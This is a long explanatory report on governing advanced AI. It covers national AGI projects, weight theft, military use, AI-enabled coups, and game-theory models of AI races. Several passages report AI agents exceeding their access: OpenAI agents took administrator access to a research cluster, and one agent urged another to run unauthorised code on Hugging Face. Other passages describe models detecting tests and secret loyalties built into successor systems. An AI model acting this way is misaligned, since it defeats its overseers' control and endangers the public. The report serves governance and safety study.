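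A state project has no customers or investors to lose, so it could stop for a year to study a strange result. A single national project could also apply one standard to all frontier work in the country. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* contrasts this single standard with a clause in Anthropic's safety policy that let the company weaken its own safeguards if a less careful developer got ahead. Such a project would have no domestic competitors, but officials who fear foreign ones may hurry as much as any chief executive.

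### Nuclear bombers and nuclear submarines

The American armed forces have handled nuclear technology for about eighty years, and their record is alarming in some parts and impressive in others. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether a disciplined, well-funded organisation with many backup systems could avoid serious accidents with nuclear weapons. Using declassified records, he found a series of near misses that the public had known little or nothing about.

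During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots thought war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them.

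In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber over the area to confirm whether the early-warning radar there was still standing if contact with it failed. This backup created a new way to start a war by mistake. Sagan pointed out that if the plane had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once and might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

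Sagan concluded from cases like these that the parts of a complicated system interact in ways nobody has predicted, and that backups can make this worse by adding more parts. He also found that organisations learn badly from near misses, because the people who report them have reputations to protect. The United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion, which counts in the Air Force's favour, but several of Sagan's cases ended well partly because of luck.

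The Navy has a much better record with reactors. It has run them at sea since 1955 and reports no reactor accident. One office, which Admiral Hyman Rickover built up, controls the reactors from design to disposal. Its director serves for eight years, much longer than most officers stay in a post, and answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. This makes it harder for a commander in a hurry to overrule or outlast the director.

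The Navy took a similar approach to keeping submarines watertight after USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Under the SUBSAFE programme, builders must document that each part meets its specification if it keeps out the sea or helps the boat to surface. Inspectors who are not responsible for cost or schedule check the evidence. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had not been fully certified.

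Both the bombers and the submarines belonged to secretive American military organisations with strict chains of command, so those features cannot explain the difference. Working with submarines does not explain it either, since the Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents. The US Navy's programmes stood out because they had an office with technical knowledge, a long institutional memory and the power to keep a boat in port. The bomber force also had a harder task, because it had to be ready to launch at a few minutes' notice and never launch by mistake, and measures that help with one often hinder the other.

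A state AI project could copy Rickover's office, but his engineers could calculate the pressure a pipe must withstand and then test the pipe. Nobody can yet write such a specification for an AI system that might detect that it is being tested, as some models do. An army that wanted the system always ready for war would also have the bomber force's problem.

### Seven safety features for a national project

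*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* tries to design the missing safeguards. Its author, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, takes no position on whether the United States should merge its leading projects into one. She asks what would make such a project less dangerous if it happened, and proposes seven features:

- rules for passing warnings quickly to the people in charge, including a protected channel for dissent;
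- procedures for pausing, with limits agreed in advance;
- a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions bind the project;
- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe;
- a division that follows foreign projects and prepares for crises;
- research into ways to verify an international agreement;
- limits on how far AI systems may take over the project's own research.

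The warning system would borrow from CRITIC, which the American government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year. Technical staff would have to report at regular intervals, and also after each large increase in training compute and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability.

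Any engineer could halt a training run by contacting one designated person, who would have no dealings with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar right to stop the production line. Keeping the training run stopped would require approval from increasingly senior staff. At four points, from before training to any later expansion of what the model may access, the team would also have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Letting the project continue would require more than a simple majority of the board.

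For what happened at OpenAI that summer, the reporting rules look more useful than the right to stop. On-call staff considered stopping the test on 27 June and saw no need to, but they might have decided differently with the May observations also in front of them. A company could adopt the reporting rules and most of the others immediately. Only a few features need a government, such as a direct line to the president and a board with legal authority from Congress.

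Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to make a convincing safety case for very advanced models before training them, and concludes that the project would then probably have to pause. The state's freedom from customers would matter most at that point, but a president who had spent a fortune to beat China would also be most tempted to replace the board. Rickover's successors have had decades to build the standing to resist such pressure, while a new board would start with none.

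### Theft of the weights

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the strongest case for state protection. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, special forces soldiers and AI researchers. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, so until the companies are secure there is "no lead for us to lose".

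A former OpenAI researcher described two security holes that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable model weights unnoticed. He said the holes stayed open for months after staff reported them. Other researchers thought that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. A special forces operator who toured a $2 billion data centre thought that sabotage costing about $20,000 could disable it, and the site's security chief expected repairs to take at least six months.

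Readers can't easily check these claims, because nearly all the sources are anonymous and asterisks replace many of the details. People who work in counterintelligence may also be inclined to overestimate spying. Harris and Harris cite some public cases, including a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. Theft therefore happens, but these cases don't show that China has a copy of everything. If it did, the continued gap between Chinese and American models would need an explanation.

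A military project would have one real advantage in guarding weights. A company with millions of customers has to keep copies of its model in many data centres with very fast connections. A project with a few thousand users could keep one or two copies and restrict the outgoing line. The 200-gigabyte model described earlier contains 1.6 × 10¹² bits. A thief could send it over a 10-gigabit line in under three minutes, whereas a line limited to one megabit a second would need

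1.6 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 18.5 days,

which gives the guards a reasonable chance of noticing. Companies can limit their lines too, but doing so costs them more. None of this helps against the ten-minute conversation.

Governments have also lost some of their most closely guarded secrets. Klaus Fuchs passed the atomic bomb design to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, and Edward Snowden copied a huge number of NSA files in 2013. NSA hacking tools leaked in 2017, and within weeks criminals or foreign agents used one in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. The 2017 leak most resembles the theft of an AI model, because the thieves obtained a working weapon that others could use immediately.

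Protection would also take time. Harris and Harris quote an expert's estimate that installing defences against ordinary operations by leading intelligence services would take 18 months to two years. Defences against those services' highest-priority operations would almost certainly need new data centres, built largely from parts made outside China. A government that took over a company in a crisis would inherit its buildings, its Chinese components and any spies already on the staff. It would also have to vet the researchers. One senior researcher said well over half of those at leading American companies were born abroad, so strict vetting could exclude many of the people who understand the project's models best.

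Guards and fences protect even less against the model itself. In July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, which a thief would also want. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security alone will not prevent such incidents as agents improve. A military site could be physically disconnected from the internet, unlike OpenAI's infrastructure. That would probably have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have stopped the agents from taking over the computers at the site. The project would also eventually have to connect the system to something to use it in war.

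Home-made projects have little to steal, but if a thief published a stolen frontier model, small groups could use it as freely as any open-weight release.

### Use in war before a system is reliable

Current American policy is a reason to worry more about this danger in military AI. The Pentagon set out its new AI strategy in three memoranda dated 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In one of them, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend.

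According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth has also described obstacles in testing and evaluation as "operational risks" and promised to blow them up. He ordered monthly reports on how fast AI is coming into use. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this rewards adoption instead of reliability. The objection is fair, though some of the Pentagon's test procedures may well be slow without making anyone safer. An officer who must report a monthly figure still has an obvious reason to deploy first and test later.

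A heavily redacted version of a Pentagon agreement with OpenAI raises a related worry about obedience, because it calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026) obtained the document through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit and reported on it in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. However, the lawsuit had sought only final contracts, and a government lawyer at first confirmed that this was one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. The document therefore shows that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but not that OpenAI accepted it.

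The Pentagon may have had an innocent reason for the request, since a model tuned for the public might refuse to discuss explosives with a bomb-disposal officer. But a count of refusals doesn't separate mistaken ones from correct ones, such as declining to pick a target because the evidence is too weak. A contractor required to lower the count would be paid to train the model out of correct refusals too.

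Fewer refusals would not make the system easier to control. OpenAI reduced the safeguards in its July test to see what the models could do. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. An agent trained to follow any instruction may follow one from another machine, or from an enemy who has broken into the network.

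Armed forces have already suffered from trusting automation too early. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. By 2003 the Patriot had been in service for almost twenty years, and it was far simpler than a language model.

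An army has advantages as a tester because it owns firing ranges, holds classified data on real radar and radio signals, and loses its own people when a weapon fails. A company that sells it a model has none of these advantages and has a financial interest in the sale. But a company can refuse terms it considers dangerous, as OpenAI says it did and as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. If the army builds the model itself, the buyer, the developer and the tester all answer to the same defence secretary.

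The Pentagon already uses company models in combat operations, so leaving AI development to private companies would not keep unreliable systems out of war. The danger comes mostly from how a military tests and uses a system, regardless of who trained it. A state-led civilian project with no military users would avoid this danger better than a private company with a defence contract.

### How much the evidence can decide

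No government is known to run its own frontier AI project, so nobody can compare a state's accidents with those of OpenAI or Anthropic. The company incidents of 2026 show that capable agents can escape careful, well-funded developers, and that some of the causes lie in training methods a state would probably copy. They do not show whether a state would do better or worse. The historical cases do not settle this either, because they involve technologies that their designers understood far better than developers understand AI, and someone who looked only at the bombers would reach the opposite conclusion from someone who looked only at the submarines.

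A secret project that puts deployment targets above testing and has no independent safety office would probably be more dangerous than today's companies, because it would repeat their mistakes and hide them from everyone else. A state project with an office like Rickover's, outside reviewers with security clearances and real authority to stop work could well be safer than a company, especially against theft. The American government has shown that it can build such an office, but it did so for submarine hulls only after 129 people had died, and the Pentagon's 2026 AI policy does not suggest that it is building one now.

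## Concentration of power under one project or several

An AI system that works properly and is never stolen could still do great harm if it obeys someone who wants to rule. Concentration of power means that a few people can make decisions that nobody else can refuse, correct or reverse. It differs from military advantage, which one country has over another, and either can exist without the other. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, yet in 1946 American voters gave the president's opponents control of Congress. In Dahomey, now Benin, 60 soldiers deposed the president in 1967, but this made the country no stronger against its neighbours.

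Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI speeds up its own development enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Who controls that project would then matter as much to foreigners as to the citizens of its own country.

### The power to refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the observation that even dictators depend on other people. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with tiny forces, such as the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's in 1981. A group that small succeeds only if the rest of the army stands aside because it fears bloodshed, is confused or thinks the coup has already succeeded. In mature democracies, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, so hardly anyone attempts a coup.

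Officials who refuse orders constrain elected leaders too. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but by then the public could see what was happening, and Nixon left office within ten months. An AI system doing the attorney general's job would refuse only if its developers had trained it to.

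Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at work such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, along with robots that can replace soldiers. Nobody has such systems yet. To estimate the size of an AI workforce, they assume that the biggest AI company will be able to run about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers. Each would work almost five times as many hours as an American employee, so together they would equal roughly 5 million to 50 billion people.

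The world has about 20 million full-time researchers. The low estimate is a quarter of that number and the high estimate is 2,500 times that number, so the calculation cannot show how powerful such a company would be. But even at the low estimate, the company would have an enormous staff who could not resign or talk to a journalist.

None of this requires the AI to malfunction, but if it has hidden aims, a coup makes matters worse. On the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter on the report *AI-enabled coups* points out that a plotter who has pushed other people aside can't easily use them to keep the AI under control.

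### Three routes to a coup

**Loyalty to the head of an institution.** Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders, even though nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them. Better instructions are hard to write, because a court and a president may disagree about what the law is. AI systems also tend to have less information about the wider situation than a human officer, and a commander could use a second AI to search for the legal argument most likely to get them to comply.

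Power would concentrate this way mainly through governments and armed forces, which already command the weapons. Competition between suppliers does not prevent this if the buyer demands the same obedience in every contract. The Pentagon's draft request for a model that rarely refuses would have been a small step in this direction, even if its purpose was innocent.

**Hidden loyalties.** A company's chief executive has the best opportunity to make AI systems secretly loyal to one person. Once AI systems build their successors, the executive could order one generation to give the next this loyalty, and no employee would need to know. Each generation would pass it on, until a later one was running military equipment.

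Current methods produce only crude deceptions, which testers can easily find. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Inspection therefore works best when inspectors have inside access. Rival companies have the skill to inspect each other's systems and a reason to do so. A single national project would have no equally capable outsider to inspect it. So although this route starts most naturally in a company, merging the companies would make it harder to block.

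Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. A competitor four months behind would then trail by three years' worth of progress. A small group with exclusive access to such advanced capabilities might hack an army's robots, or design its own weapons and have automated factories build them before anyone noticed.

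Access to the best models can also narrow inside a project. Researchers need these models for their work until AI takes over their jobs, and a chief executive or president can cite security as a reason to keep everyone else out. This can happen in a company or a government, but the opportunity is greatest in a state-led project that has absorbed its domestic competitors, because nobody else in the country has comparable AI.

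Home-made projects are badly placed for all three routes because they have no troops, few government customers and no lead. A military project is the best placed because whoever controls it already has weapons and a chain of command, while a company would have to steal or build an army. But the head of a company may find it easier to act unobserved until it does so.

Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and armies to buy from several developers and divide control of their robots among several officers. A determined leader could undo some of these safeguards. They reply that many people would seize power only if it were easy, so making it harder would prevent many attempts. That is plausible for a chief executive who stumbles on an opportunity, but less so for a president who has spent years removing obstacles.

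### The argument against a single Western project

The same concern lies behind an essay from December 2024 by Davidson and Hadshar, in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*. Centralisation, as they use the word, means merging the leading Western projects or closing all but one, so that only one organisation trains frontier models from scratch. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A merger would end competition between Western developers, but regulation could do much of the same work.
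2. It would probably make the race with China more intense.
3. Several projects could guard their models well enough if the government provided or demanded good security.
4. A single project would have far more power than any one of several, and its safeguards would be easier to remove.
5. Therefore a merger would probably do more harm than good.

They argue that competition also gives rivals reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research. Some commenters doubted this. One noted in 2025 that customers, himself included, had moved to more capable models that blatantly lied to them. A reply from the authors' side accepted the point but doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better.

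The premise about China could support either one project or several. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to stop and test. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a programme that politicians had promoted as a way to beat China would be hard to halt halfway. A commenter observed that a single project is easier to stop because fewer people have to agree, but that doesn't help if those people have staked their careers on winning.

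On security, another commenter supposed that a thief has a 50% chance of robbing a single project. With three projects the thief has to divide the effort, so the chance falls to 33% each, but the chance of at least one success rises to

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%.

The reply to the commenter was that the main concern is whether each project is secure enough, and that the government could probably bring two to five projects up to a high standard. If it cut the chance of theft to 5% for each project, the chance of theft from at least one of three would be about 14%. The commenter is right that extra projects add risk, but the security of each project matters more than their number.

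The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A company sells its best models partly because a rival would otherwise take its customers, so competition gives the public access to strong AI without anyone having to require it. A government could require a single project to sell access too, but a later government could drop the requirement. The authors had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits on it.

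The most serious objection to having several projects is that each one might accidentally produce an AI system with dangerous aims. If one dangerous system can do more damage than a safe one can prevent, fewer projects are better. If each project independently carries a 5% risk, the chance of disaster is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six.

The reply was that one good project might also rescue the rest, for example by finding a reliable alignment method and sharing it. The objector thought this possible but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. The calculation also assumes that the projects' outcomes are independent. If developers use similar training methods, they will tend to fail together, so extra projects add less risk than calculated and less chance of a rescue.

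A compromise proposed in the comments would have one organisation do the basic training and safety tests, and nothing else. More than five companies would adapt and sell the resulting models. This would remove the contest to train ever larger models while keeping competition for customers. The organisation would still have the newest model before anyone else, so the ban on using it for other purposes would have to hold when breaking it was most tempting.

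### Bostrom's open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. The host government, probably the American one, would write the safety rules and could block a dangerous product. It would also promise not to seize the companies or force out foreign shareholders.

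Bostrom describes the result as a kind of dual veto. A major step needs the consent of both the company and its host government, whereas a project modelled on the Manhattan Project needs only the government's. He adds that the Manhattan Project itself was hardly under democratic control. A handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

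He also argues that a company would be fairer to the rest of the world. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2% of humanity, shared a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Global share ownership is also very unequal, but he estimates its coefficient at 0.90 to 0.92.

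This comparison is more informative about money than about control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Suppose founders and other key parties hold 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and the public holds the other 99% in the bottom class. This group of founders and key parties then has 1,000 votes for every 99 the public has, or 91% of the total. Bostrom calls the numbers illustrative and would like votes to be widely spread, but his model allows them to be concentrated.

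He suggests a technical way to give foreign investors a say. Nine countries, for example, could each hold a cryptographic key, and the company's data centres would run only while at least four of them kept sending signed messages. Any six countries could then stop the machines by staying silent, but no country could do so alone. Washington would have to let foreign countries switch off the computers behind its most important technology, and it would probably agree only if it badly wanted their money or cooperation.

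The dual veto has two weaknesses. It works only on decisions that both sides can see, so it offers little protection against a hidden loyalty. Competition also weakens it. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. A company's veto over government use is strongest when no other company can do the work, which is also when the company has the most power.

### Testing the two arguments

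#### An elected government with one project

If a country with free elections and independent courts merged its AI companies into one national project, thousands of people would work there at first, and a president who wanted help with a coup would need many of them. If AI did most of the work a few years later, the president would need only the project's director, and the director might not need the president at all. In a scenario from Davidson and colleagues, the head of an American project has his AI workforce build hidden loyalties into the army's machines, then uses those machines to surround the White House.

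Buying military AI from several developers would make this harder, but the country no longer has several. It could still give the legislature its own access to the best model and its own technical staff, and require different teams to approve each stage of training. Under Bostrom's model, the president would also have to win over the board of a company with foreign shareholders, which is a real obstacle for a president but a much smaller one for a director who keeps the plan secret.

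#### Three rival companies and weak oversight

Suppose three companies have equally good systems and the government barely supervises them. None can easily take over the country, because the other two could detect its attacks and help the government resist. But all three cut corners on safety to keep up with each other. Then one automates its research and makes three years' worth of progress in four months, which concentrates power in that company without anyone having decided to merge the three.

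A small gap between companies therefore protects people more than a large number of companies at the outset. Davidson and Hadshar suggest forcing the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. This would limit the gap, but somebody would have to enforce it, and a government too weak to supervise three equal companies could hardly discipline one that had pulled far ahead. Bostrom's model fails here too, because the government is too weak to exercise its half of the dual veto.

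#### Weights that anyone may download

In the last case every frontier model is open-weight. No president or chief executive has exclusive access, and anyone can examine the models for hidden loyalties. But anyone can also remove the safeguards. Suppose ten million people run such a model, one in a million of them wants to kill as many people as possible, and each of those ten has a 5% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

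1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

These numbers are invented, and good defences could make the true risk far smaller. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's essay made the underlying point when he said he would not want several owners for other weapons of mass destruction either. Davidson and Hadshar agreed, and hoped that rules and good security could restrict the dangerous abilities without reducing the number of projects. Open weights rule out such restrictions, because anyone who downloads the useful abilities also gets the dangerous ones.

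Open weights also spread power less evenly than they seem to. Someone with one computer can run one copy of a suitable model, while the owner of a large data centre can run millions. One copy might be enough to help a murderer design a disease, but it would be little use against a government or company running millions of copies. Publishing all model weights could therefore spread the means of mass killing while leaving most of the political power with whoever owns the most chips.

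Keeping dangerous AI abilities secret concentrates power in the few people allowed to use them. Davidson and colleagues would share general planning and analysis abilities as widely as possible and put weapons research under close government supervision. Where even general abilities are too dangerous to publish, they would still give access to many people across the AI company, its auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government. A group of a few hundred people who watch each other is less likely to stage a coup than a group of three, and less likely to include a mass murderer than a group of ten million.

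### What each side concedes

Davidson and Hadshar say it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people in their field put it, and accept that someone more worried about misalignment might rank the dangers differently. In a later comment, one of the two, apparently Davidson, said that conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six. The coups report likewise allows for a single project if other dangers make it necessary.

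Their critics concede that a single project could go badly in the wrong hands. One of them stopped weighing the advantages of a government project because he expected the president to appoint someone who did not care about the dangers. The authors agree that whether either arrangement is done well or badly probably matters more than the number of projects.

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. He admits that China would probably continue its own work even if it could buy shares in an American company. He also expects that AI may change too fast for ordinary regulation, so officials would have to meet the developer regularly or even work inside it. Working more closely together would make the government's and the developer's vetoes less independent, and if the president and the chief executive wanted the same thing, neither might use their veto.

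## Why rivals race, and what racing does to safety

Bostrom expects that China would carry on with its own work, and the most common argument against slowing down rests on the same expectation, that if one country stops, the other will build the system instead. That fear turns competition into a race. Two companies that grow quickly because customers want their products may look like racers from outside, but they would not slow down if the fear went away, whereas racers might.

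### The security dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when a state arms itself to be safer, its neighbours feel less safe and arm too, and everyone ends up worse off although nobody meant to attack. The dilemma is worst when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes the two hard to tell apart, because a model that finds weaknesses in a country's own software for engineers to repair will also find weaknesses in a rival's.

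The security dilemma explains why rival states fear each other, but whether they could agree to stop racing depends on what each expects to gain or lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, sets out these gains and losses in tables. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once between developing AGI carefully and hurrying, without knowing what the other will choose. One country is certain to build AGI first, and it gets A while the other gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a careful country facing one that hurries wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either hurries, both lose c because of the added danger of accidents, misuse and war.

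Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter. Two countries that make the same choice can each expect 6. If only one hurries, it can expect 8 and the careful one 4. All these figures are before subtracting c, which both pay unless both are careful. If c is 1, the results are as follows, with Country 1's result first in each cell:

| Hurrying costs 1 | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 hurries |
|---|---|---|
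| Country 1 is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 hurries | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Country 1 does better by hurrying, whether Country 2 is careful (7 instead of 6) or hurries too (5 instead of 3). Country 2 reasons the same way, so both hurry and get 5, when they could have had 6 by both being careful. A promise to be careful would not help, because each would gain by breaking it.

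If c is 4, the table changes:

| Hurrying costs 4 | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Country 1 hurries | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. Each country now does best to be careful if its rival is careful, and to hurry only if its rival hurries. The situation is stable if both are careful or if both hurry, because neither country gains by changing its choice alone.

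The two tables differ only in c, the loss from hurrying. The game changes when c passes (½ − x)(A − B), here 2, which is a country's expected gain from hurrying while its rival is careful. The same two governments could therefore be in either game, depending on how dangerous they think a hurried victory would be. President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), fits the first table much better than the second.

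In a stag hunt, a country should be careful if it thinks its rival is likely enough to be careful too. In the second table, "likely enough" means at least 50%. In general the threshold is 2/c, where c is the loss from hurrying, so if the loss were 20, a 10% chance would be enough.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the danger the same way. If one government thinks winning is safe, as in the first table, and the other is worried, as in the second, the confident government will hurry whatever the other does. The worried one can work this out, so it will hurry too, even though it would have preferred to avoid a race.

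In another version of the model, the countries earn something from AI in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has probability q of arriving in each round, and both countries keep to one strategy throughout. Mutual care is then stable if the careful strategy earns more than the hurried one by at least

(2 − c) × q / (1 − q)

per round. With the first table's cost of 1, this comes to 0.11 if q is 10% and to 1 if q is 50%, so restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Careful work might well earn more for a while, since accidents can force a developer to stop, as OpenAI's did in 2026. A country can also threaten to hurry for ever if its rival cheats, but only if it would notice the cheating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up over time and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

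### How a close rival lowers the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each team has a certain skill and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the first AI counts, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

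A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skills, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader picks safety level s, the follower can win only by going just below s − d. It has two options:

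- win with a safety level of about s − d, which is worth s − d to it;
- let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e).

The follower will let the leader win as long as s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it picks the highest level at which the follower still has no reason to undercut it:

s = min(1, d/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to 50%. The more skilled team wins either way, but it has to give up safety because the follower would otherwise overtake it by taking fewer precautions.

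If both teams' skills are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, small leads are more common than large ones. The probability density of a lead d is 2(1 − d), so at e = 1 the average chance of disaster is

∫₀¹ (1 − d) × 2(1 − d) dd = 2/3 ≈ 67%.

At e = 0.5, any team with a lead of more than 0.5 can choose complete safety, and the average falls to 5/12, or about 42%. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula gives the same two results.

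These percentages depend on how much speed a team gains by giving up its precautions, so they are not forecasts. If skills ranged from 0 to 4 while safety still ranged from 0 to 1, skipping precautions would help a team less, and the average at e = 1 would drop from 67% to 23%. The model is more useful for showing which changes make a race safer. A larger lead and less enmity both help, while a close race between bitter rivals is the worst case.

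Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to skills between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Every team's skill | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

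A team that knows it is weak drops precautions to compensate, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's skill, including its own. But if enmity between teams is moderate, they can be safer knowing everyone's skill than knowing only their own, because a leader that can see it is well ahead has less reason to drop precautions.

Extra teams usually make disaster more likely, as the table shows, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With skills between 0 and 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because the winner among five is less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

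The finding about knowledge may not apply to inspections, although they also give rivals more information about each other. The teams in this model learn about skill and have no agreement to check, whereas inspectors mainly check whether rivals are behaving as agreed, for example by keeping their precautions. According to Abraham and colleagues, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager showed in 2024 that changing what racers know can also promote cooperation.

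### When governments can only race or pause

Governments may not be able to adjust safety as finely as Armstrong and colleagues suppose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause until it is completely safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster. A state that pauses can still win later. Luck also affects the outcome, so the more capable state doesn't always win.

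A safe victory is worth 1, and a disaster costs C, which can be more than 1. This is partly a change of units from the older model, though Roussel and colleagues present it as a departure. If losing safely is worth 0, a cost of C corresponds to an enmity of 1/(1 + C) in the older model, so C = 4 corresponds to an enmity of 0.2. The two-way choice and the element of luck change the results more.

The table uses their formulas for a winner-takes-all race in which luck matters little. A lead of 0.2 is slightly more than the 0.15 a state gains by dropping its precautions.

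| Cost of a disaster (C) | States are level | One state leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The most surprising result is that at C = 2 the leader pauses while the follower races. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but it also cuts the chance of disaster from 15% to under 6%, which the leader considers a good trade. Someone who thinks a country should never slow down alone has to explain why this calculation is wrong, for instance because the lead is smaller or a disaster is less likely.

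There are good reasons to question the model. It assumes that a pause removes all the danger, but nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence safe, or whether anyone can. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

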